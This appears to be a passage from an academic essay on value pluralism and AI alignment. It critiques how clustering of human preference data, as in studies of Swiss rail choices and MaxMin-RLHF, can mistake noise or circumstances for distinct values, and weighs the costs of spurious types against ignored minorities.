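Philosophers usually use "pluralism" in a different sense. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Value Pluralism* (2006) defines moral pluralism as the view that there are several moral values, which don't reduce to each other or to a single "supervalue". Monists think there is only one ultimate value, such as happiness. Isaiah Berlin, the best-known pluralist, believed that genuine values often conflict. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Isaiah Berlin* explains that he thought mercy can clash with justice, or liberty with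 equality, even when nobody has misunderstood either value, and that there is no common measure for deciding in the abstract which matters more. One person can face such a conflict, so Berlin's claim doesn't depend on disagreement between people.

Finally, many AI researchers use "pluralism" for the claim that AI systems should serve people with differing values. *A Roadmap to Pluralistic Alignment* (Sorensen, Moore and colleagues, 2024) describes three ways a language model could do this. An Overton pluralistic model presents all the reasonable answers to a question, a steerable one adopts a perspective on request, and a distributionally pluralistic one gives each answer as often as a chosen population would.

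Writers often move between these claims without noticing. *VALUEFLOW* (2026) starts from irreducible moral values and moves directly to designs that capture diversity among users. *Toward a Theory of Value in AI Alignment* (2026) defines pluralism as the view that several things are good in themselves, then adds that values are culturally relative and vary across societies. But everyone could agree on the same list of irreducible values. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that moral pluralism doesn't entail relativism, and that a person can defend tolerating different value systems without believing in plural moral values.

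### What the number of types can show

A single reward vector can contain many values. A judge who cares about both mercy and justice has a weight for each. If all judges had the same two weights, a correct analysis would find one type. Several types can also share one ultimate value. If everyone ultimately valued only pleasure, but some people enjoyed parks and others enjoyed cafés, a correct analysis would find two types. The number of types is therefore not evidence for or against Berlin's view.

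The reward model assumes a common scale, so it can't test that view. *The Specification Trap* (2025) argues that if Berlin is right, no consistent utility function can represent human values completely, and there is no correct set of weights to discover. *AI Pluralism and the Worlds It Misses* (2026) makes a similar point about the labels, rankings and scores that learning procedures often need. Still, people have to choose even between things they can't rank, and a weighted sum may summarise their choices well without measuring what the options are worth. Some pluralists also accept comparisons between values, including the philosopher James Griffin, who denies that plural values have to be incomparable.

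Choices between values that a person can't compare may even look like noise. Suppose someone can't rank an hour with a friend against an hour of study, and picks each half the time. If studying becomes slightly more useful, they still can't rank the two and still pick each half the time. The Boltzmann rule can fit this only with a β near zero or a negligible weight on usefulness.

The number of demonstrator types can't settle whether AI systems should serve differing values, because that is a question about what developers ought to do. Even if all users shared one reward, a developer might want a model to present several reasonable answers because the evidence is inconclusive.

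A steerably pluralistic model needs a list of perspectives, and spurious types would add perspectives that nobody holds. Sorensen and colleagues warn that defining groups too broadly can stereotype the people in them. A distributionally pluralistic model can go wrong even without clustering. If everyone prefers the same answer but chooses it only 73 percent of the time, a model that matches their choices will give an answer nobody prefers 27 percent of the time.

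Kasirzadeh (2024), in *Plurality of Value Pluralism and AI Value Alignment*, warns of "pluralistic value-washing", in which superficial appeals to pluralism hide a monistic approach. A developer could easily misuse a count of spurious types in this way.

### The argument and a test case

To conclude that people differ in what they value, an analyst needs four premises:

1. The data favour more than one cluster.
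2. The extra clusters don't come from the prior, the sampler or the analyst's choice of how many to allow.
3. The clusters differ in reward, and not merely in noise, patience or circumstances.
4. People with different rewards have different values.

*Learning the Value Systems of Societies from Preferences* (Holgado-Sánchez, Billhardt and colleagues, 2025) provides a good test case. It analyses a Swiss survey in which 388 people each made nine choices between two train routes. The routes differed in travel time, cost, number of changes and headway (the interval between trains). The paper assumes that time efficiency, cost efficiency and comfort guided these choices, and describes each "value system" by three positive weights that add up to 1.

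Their method isn't a Dirichlet process mixture. It repeatedly assigns each traveller to the value system that best represents their choices and then refits the value systems, up to a maximum number that the analyst sets. But the inference from clusters to values is the same. With three clusters, the averages over ten runs were:

| Main value | Weights (time, cost, comfort) | Travellers | On business | Shopping | Household income |
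|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Comfort | 0.02, 0.05, 0.92 | 262 | 6 percent | 9 percent | $75,000 |
| Time | 0.70, 0.04, 0.26 | 88 | 23 percent | 3 percent | $84,000 |
| Cost | 0.05, 0.89, 0.06 | 38 | 3 percent | 16 percent | $69,000 |
| Everyone | | 388 | 9 percent | 8 percent | $77,000 |

### Does a better fit show that there are groups?

A single value system matched 80.7 percent of the travellers' choices. Two value systems matched 81.5 percent and three matched 84.5 percent.

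However, the method uses a traveller's nine choices to assign them to a value system, so the fit to those choices would improve even if all the travellers were alike. Suppose people choose between routes by tossing a coin. Any one model will match half their choices on average. But if the analyst has two models that always make opposite predictions, and assigns each person to the one that better matches their nine choices, the average match rises to 64 percent. An improvement of four percentage points on the choices used to assign travellers is therefore weak evidence for distinct groups.

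Longer records reduce this problem. With 200 coin tosses per person, the match would rise only to about 53 percent. An analyst with short records can instead penalise extra clusters, as a Bayesian comparison does, or assign people to clusters using some of their choices and test the assignments on the rest.

The clusters may also compensate for a reward function of the wrong form. In a supplementary test, Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues dropped the three values and fitted one flexible reward function to all 388 travellers. It matched about 96 percent of their choices. A single value system whose components only roughly followed the definitions of time, cost and comfort matched 89.5 percent, more than the three stricter value systems together. These networks had roughly 2,700 adjustable parameters for 3,492 choices, so they may have partly memorised the data. Even so, most travellers could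 share one reward that isn't a simple weighted sum of the three values. The researchers conclude that the travellers' preferences are more complex than such a sum.

### Who chooses the number?

Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues tried maximum cluster counts between 2 and 12, and the method always used the maximum. Their index for balancing fit against distinctness was best with two clusters, but they chose three because two fitted hardly better than one.

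*Learning Sexism Detection Using Multi-Agent Perspectivist Preference Optimization* (2026) involved a similar decision. The study grouped annotators who judged whether texts were sexist, using features that included how often they answered "yes" and how often they agreed with others. For the Spanish annotators, a standard measure of separation was better for two clusters (0.465) than for three (0.349). The study used three, partly because this reduced the average gap between an annotator's rate of "yes" answers and the cluster's average by 40 percent, from 0.099 to 0.059. But if those rates were spread evenly over a range, with no groups, cutting the range into three equal parts instead of two would still reduce the gap by 33 percent.

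An analyst can reply that the exact number of types doesn't matter, because more than one is enough to show that people hold different values. This is a good reply if every reasonable analysis separates roughly the same people. In all ten runs on the Swiss data, the cluster that favoured speed contained more business travellers, and the one that favoured low cost contained more shoppers. This pattern is unlikely to be an accident of the algorithm's starting point, but we can't tell from it why those travellers chose differently.

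### Reward, noise or circumstances?

The Swiss analysis uses the Bradley–Terry model, the Boltzmann rule for two options, with no separate β for each person. The network that scores the routes can adjust the noise level only for everyone at once. Since each person's three weights must add up to 1, the model can't represent a careless traveller by shrinking all three either.

With nine choices each, this could put many people in the wrong cluster. Suppose a traveller wants comfort, and the more comfortable route is always slower. If they choose the comfortable route 90 percent of the time, the chance that they take the faster route in most of their nine choices is below 0.1 percent. If they are careless and choose the comfortable route only 60 percent of the time, that chance is 27 percent, and they would then look as if they cared more about speed.

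Travellers' circumstances could also explain the clusters. The time cluster contains less than a quarter of the travellers but just over half of those on business, and the cost cluster has the lowest average income. The same person may choose a fast train to a meeting on Tuesday, when their employer pays for the ticket, and a comfortable one on Saturday, without any change in values.

Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues treat the link between clusters and trip purpose as a sign that the clusters reflect real intentions. The link suggests that the clusters aren't random, but people with the same values could have ended up in different clusters because they were making different trips. Trip purpose can't be the whole explanation, since more than three quarters of the people in the time cluster weren't travelling on business. Observing the same people on both kinds of trip would show how much of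 the difference is due to the person rather than the trip. The researchers suggest separating people's goals from their values in future work.

*Learning the Value Systems of Societies with Preference-based Multi-objective Reinforcement Learning* (Holgado-Sánchez, Vamplew and colleagues, 2026) extends the method to sequences of decisions and tests it in simulated environments. The weights again add up to 1. The formulation allows a discount factor, but the same one for everyone, so the method can't attribute a difference between two people to patience.

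Zuccato, Vinciotti and Vitelli (2026), in *Bayesian nonparametric Mallows model for clustering preference data*, come closer to separating noise from preference. They use a Dirichlet process mixture to group people who rank items such as films. Each cluster has its own consensus ranking and precision. The probability of a person's ranking falls exponentially with its distance from the consensus, and it falls faster when the precision is higher.

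An analyst can therefore see when two clusters have the same consensus ranking and differ only in how closely people follow it, but the model still counts them as two clusters. To learn how many kinds of preference there are, the analyst should count distinct consensus rankings, and treat rankings that differ by only a swap or two with caution.

### Is a different reward a different value?

Even a real difference in reward may not reflect a difference in values. Two commuters may care equally about their families and their free time, but the richer one pays for the fast train because the fare means giving up less. Other commuters may share the same values but disagree about facts, such as whether the fast train is often late.

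People may also understand the same word differently. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* gives the example of annotators who rate how "helpful" an answer is. One may take the word to mean informative, and another emotionally supportive. Each applies their own meaning consistently, so repeating the questions wouldn't reveal the problem.

The studies of value systems assume that people largely agree on what each value means. In the Swiss case, the researchers defined the values by route features, treating a route as more comfortable if it had fewer changes and a shorter headway. The survey didn't record seating or crowding, so we can't use it to check whether travellers would accept this definition. But the researchers' general method also lets the analyst ask each person which of two options better fits a given value, which would test whether people share the same meaning.

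Some responses may not express any preference. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* reports that one annotator scored the same friendly reply to "Hello" 10, 50 and 100 out of 100 on three occasions. The study examined 44 cases in which an annotator gave clearly different scores to the same exchange, and classified 25 of them as reflecting no real preference. By its criteria, a genuine preference tends to last, survive rewording, predict what the person does and fit with their related attitudes. An analyst could apply these criteria to types, for instance by checking whether people stay in the same type when they answer again months later.

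For some purposes, a difference in reward is enough. A railway company, for example, may only want to know who will pay for a faster train. Calling it a difference in "values" suggests that people would still disagree if their incomes, beliefs or circumstances changed. To support that claim, the analyst needs evidence beyond the original choices, as well as the kind of normative assumption that Armstrong and Mindermann showed to be unavoidable.

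### Mistaking a minority for noise

An analyst worried about spurious types can make the opposite mistake and dismiss a real disagreement. Sorensen and colleagues criticise standard methods of training on human feedback for treating variation between people as noise. *Relative Principals, Pluralistic Alignment, and the Structural Value Alignment Problem* (2026) similarly argues that aligning a model with average preferences smooths over legitimate differences between groups.

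Chakraborty, Qiu and colleagues (2024) measured this effect in *MaxMin-RLHF*. They used GPT-4 to simulate two groups of users with different tastes, trained a single reward model on both groups' comparisons, and tested how often it predicted each group's preferences.

| Majority to minority | Accuracy for the majority | Accuracy for the minority |
|---|---|---|
| 1 to 1 | 67 percent | 70 percent |
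| 2 to 1 | 73 percent | 49 percent |
| 6 to 1 | 72 percent | 45 percent |
| 10 to 1 | 72 percent | 42 percent |

When the majority was ten times the size of the minority, the single reward did worse than chance for the minority. Chakraborty and colleagues also prove a lower bound on the distance between the single reward and a group's own reward. The bound is proportional to ε(1 − η), where η is the group's share of the population and ε measures how distinctive its preferences are. It is therefore largest for small groups with distinctive preferences.

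A model with more than one type, or with personal noise levels, can still hide a minority. A strongly coarsened posterior or a tolerance for each cluster can merge a small group with the majority. Personal noise levels can hide a minority in a less obvious way. Suppose 80 percent of people prefer option A and 20 percent prefer option B, and everyone picks their preferred option 73 percent of the time. If the analyst fits one shared reward and a β of at least zero for each person, typical members of the minority will receive a β of zero, and the analyst would report that a fifth of the population has no preference.

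One way to detect this is to check whether the people with the lowest β agree with each other. Two people who guess make the same choice 50 percent of the time, while two members of this minority do so 61 percent of the time. The difference is hard to see in a single pair but becomes clear over many people and questions.

Removing inconsistent people from the data carries a similar risk. When *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* excluded the least consistent annotators from a data set on harmful prompts, the majority verdict changed for 18.6 percent of prompts. The more consistent annotators gave harm ratings about 13 points higher on a 100-point scale. Demographic and ideological traits explained little of the inconsistency, so the filter doesn't seem to single out an identifiable group.

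The filter may still favour one point of view. An annotator who rates nearly everything above 90 has less room to be inconsistent than one who uses the whole scale, so the filter may remove some people who are simply drawing finer distinctions. The study does not establish whether filtering improves the resulting models.

Extra noise parameters don't necessarily distinguish someone with no preference from someone whose preference depends on the wording. These two people need different treatment, so the richer noise model that some researchers prefer may not be enough to handle inconsistency.

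### A rule that protects the worst-off type

How much harm each mistake does depends on how people use the types. Chakraborty and colleagues use them to train a language model by a max-min rule, which maximises the reward of whichever group fares worst. The full objective also penalises the model for moving too far from its starting point. Their algorithm finds the groups by assigning each user to the reward that best explains that user's comparisons, refitting the rewards and repeating. The analyst sets the number of groups beforehand, and the groups have no noise parameters of their own.

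The rule helped in their simulations, where the groups were real. The algorithm sorted all the users correctly after four passes. In one test, the trained model's answers beat the original model's 57.5 percent of the time by one group's standards and 60 percent by the other's. A model trained with a single reward on data with a 10-to-1 majority scored 55 and 45 percent. *MPO* (2025), which proposes an alternative, notes that the max-min method requires a lot of computation and can be unstable in training.

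The same rule can do great damage when the groups are spurious. In the earlier example with a fixed reward length and too high a β₀, everyone liked two features equally, but the analyst could fit their choices exactly with four types. Suppose a developer has to choose one option for everyone: neither feature (0, 0), only the first (1, 0), or both (1, 1). Providing only the second feature gives the same worst score as providing only the first.

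| Inferred weights | Share | Reward from (0, 0) | Reward from (1, 0) | Reward from (1, 1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.71, 0.71 | 46 percent | 0 | 0.71 | 1.41 |
| 0.71, −0.71 | 22 percent | 0 | 0.71 | 0 |
| −0.71, 0.71 | 22 percent | 0 | −0.71 | 0 |
| −0.71, −0.71 | 10 percent | 0 | −0.71 | −1.41 |
| Worst-off type | | 0 | −0.71 | −1.41 |

The max-min rule chooses (0, 0), although every real person in this population would prefer (1, 1). Each of them loses a reward of 1.41 to protect a type that doesn't exist. A rule that averaged the types' inferred rewards, weighted by their shares, would choose (1, 1), with an average of 0.51.

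The max-min rule does not weight types by size, so a type with 1 percent of the population could block (1, 1) just as easily. This makes the rule especially risky with a Dirichlet process mixture, which tends to produce small surplus clusters even when the behaviour model is correct.

The two-type version of the example is less extreme. People seem to disagree only about the second feature. The rule would provide only the first feature, and everyone would get half the reward they could have had.

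Changing the scale doesn't solve the problem. Comparisons reveal only differences in reward, so the developer has to choose a zero point for each type. One option is to score each type from 0 for its worst outcome to 1 for its best. In the four-type example, the scores of the first and last types then always add up to 1, so the worst-off type can't score more than 0.5. The developer can reach 0.5 by tossing a coin to choose between (0, 0) and (1, 1), but the real people would again get only half of what they could have had.

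### Weighing the two errors

Suppose a tenth of the population really dislikes both features. If the developer dismisses them as noise and chooses (1, 1), each of them loses 1.41. In the earlier case, everyone lost 1.41 because the developer believed in a spurious type, so the total loss was ten times as large. But when the developer dismisses a real minority, the whole loss falls on its members, who may lose again in every later decision for the same reason.

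The balance changes if the system can treat people individually. If a tenth of the population wrongly ends up in the type that dislikes both features, each of them misses a reward of 1.41. If the type is real and the developer ignores it, each of its members also loses 1.41. Letting people change their own settings would reduce both losses.

The developer can also assign a probability to a type being real. Suppose there is a 5 percent chance that the last type is real. The expected reward of (1, 1) for the people in it is 0.95 × 1.41 − 0.05 × 1.41, or 1.27. This is positive, so the developer has no reason to reject (1, 1) on their account. On this calculation, the developer should reject it because of the last type only if that type is more likely than not to be real.

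The threshold would be lower if the type's members had more to lose. If they would lose 10 under (1, 1) instead of 1.41, a 13 percent chance that the type is real would be enough to reject (1, 1). A developer who can't rule out such a loss should ask the people in that cluster what they want before choosing for them.
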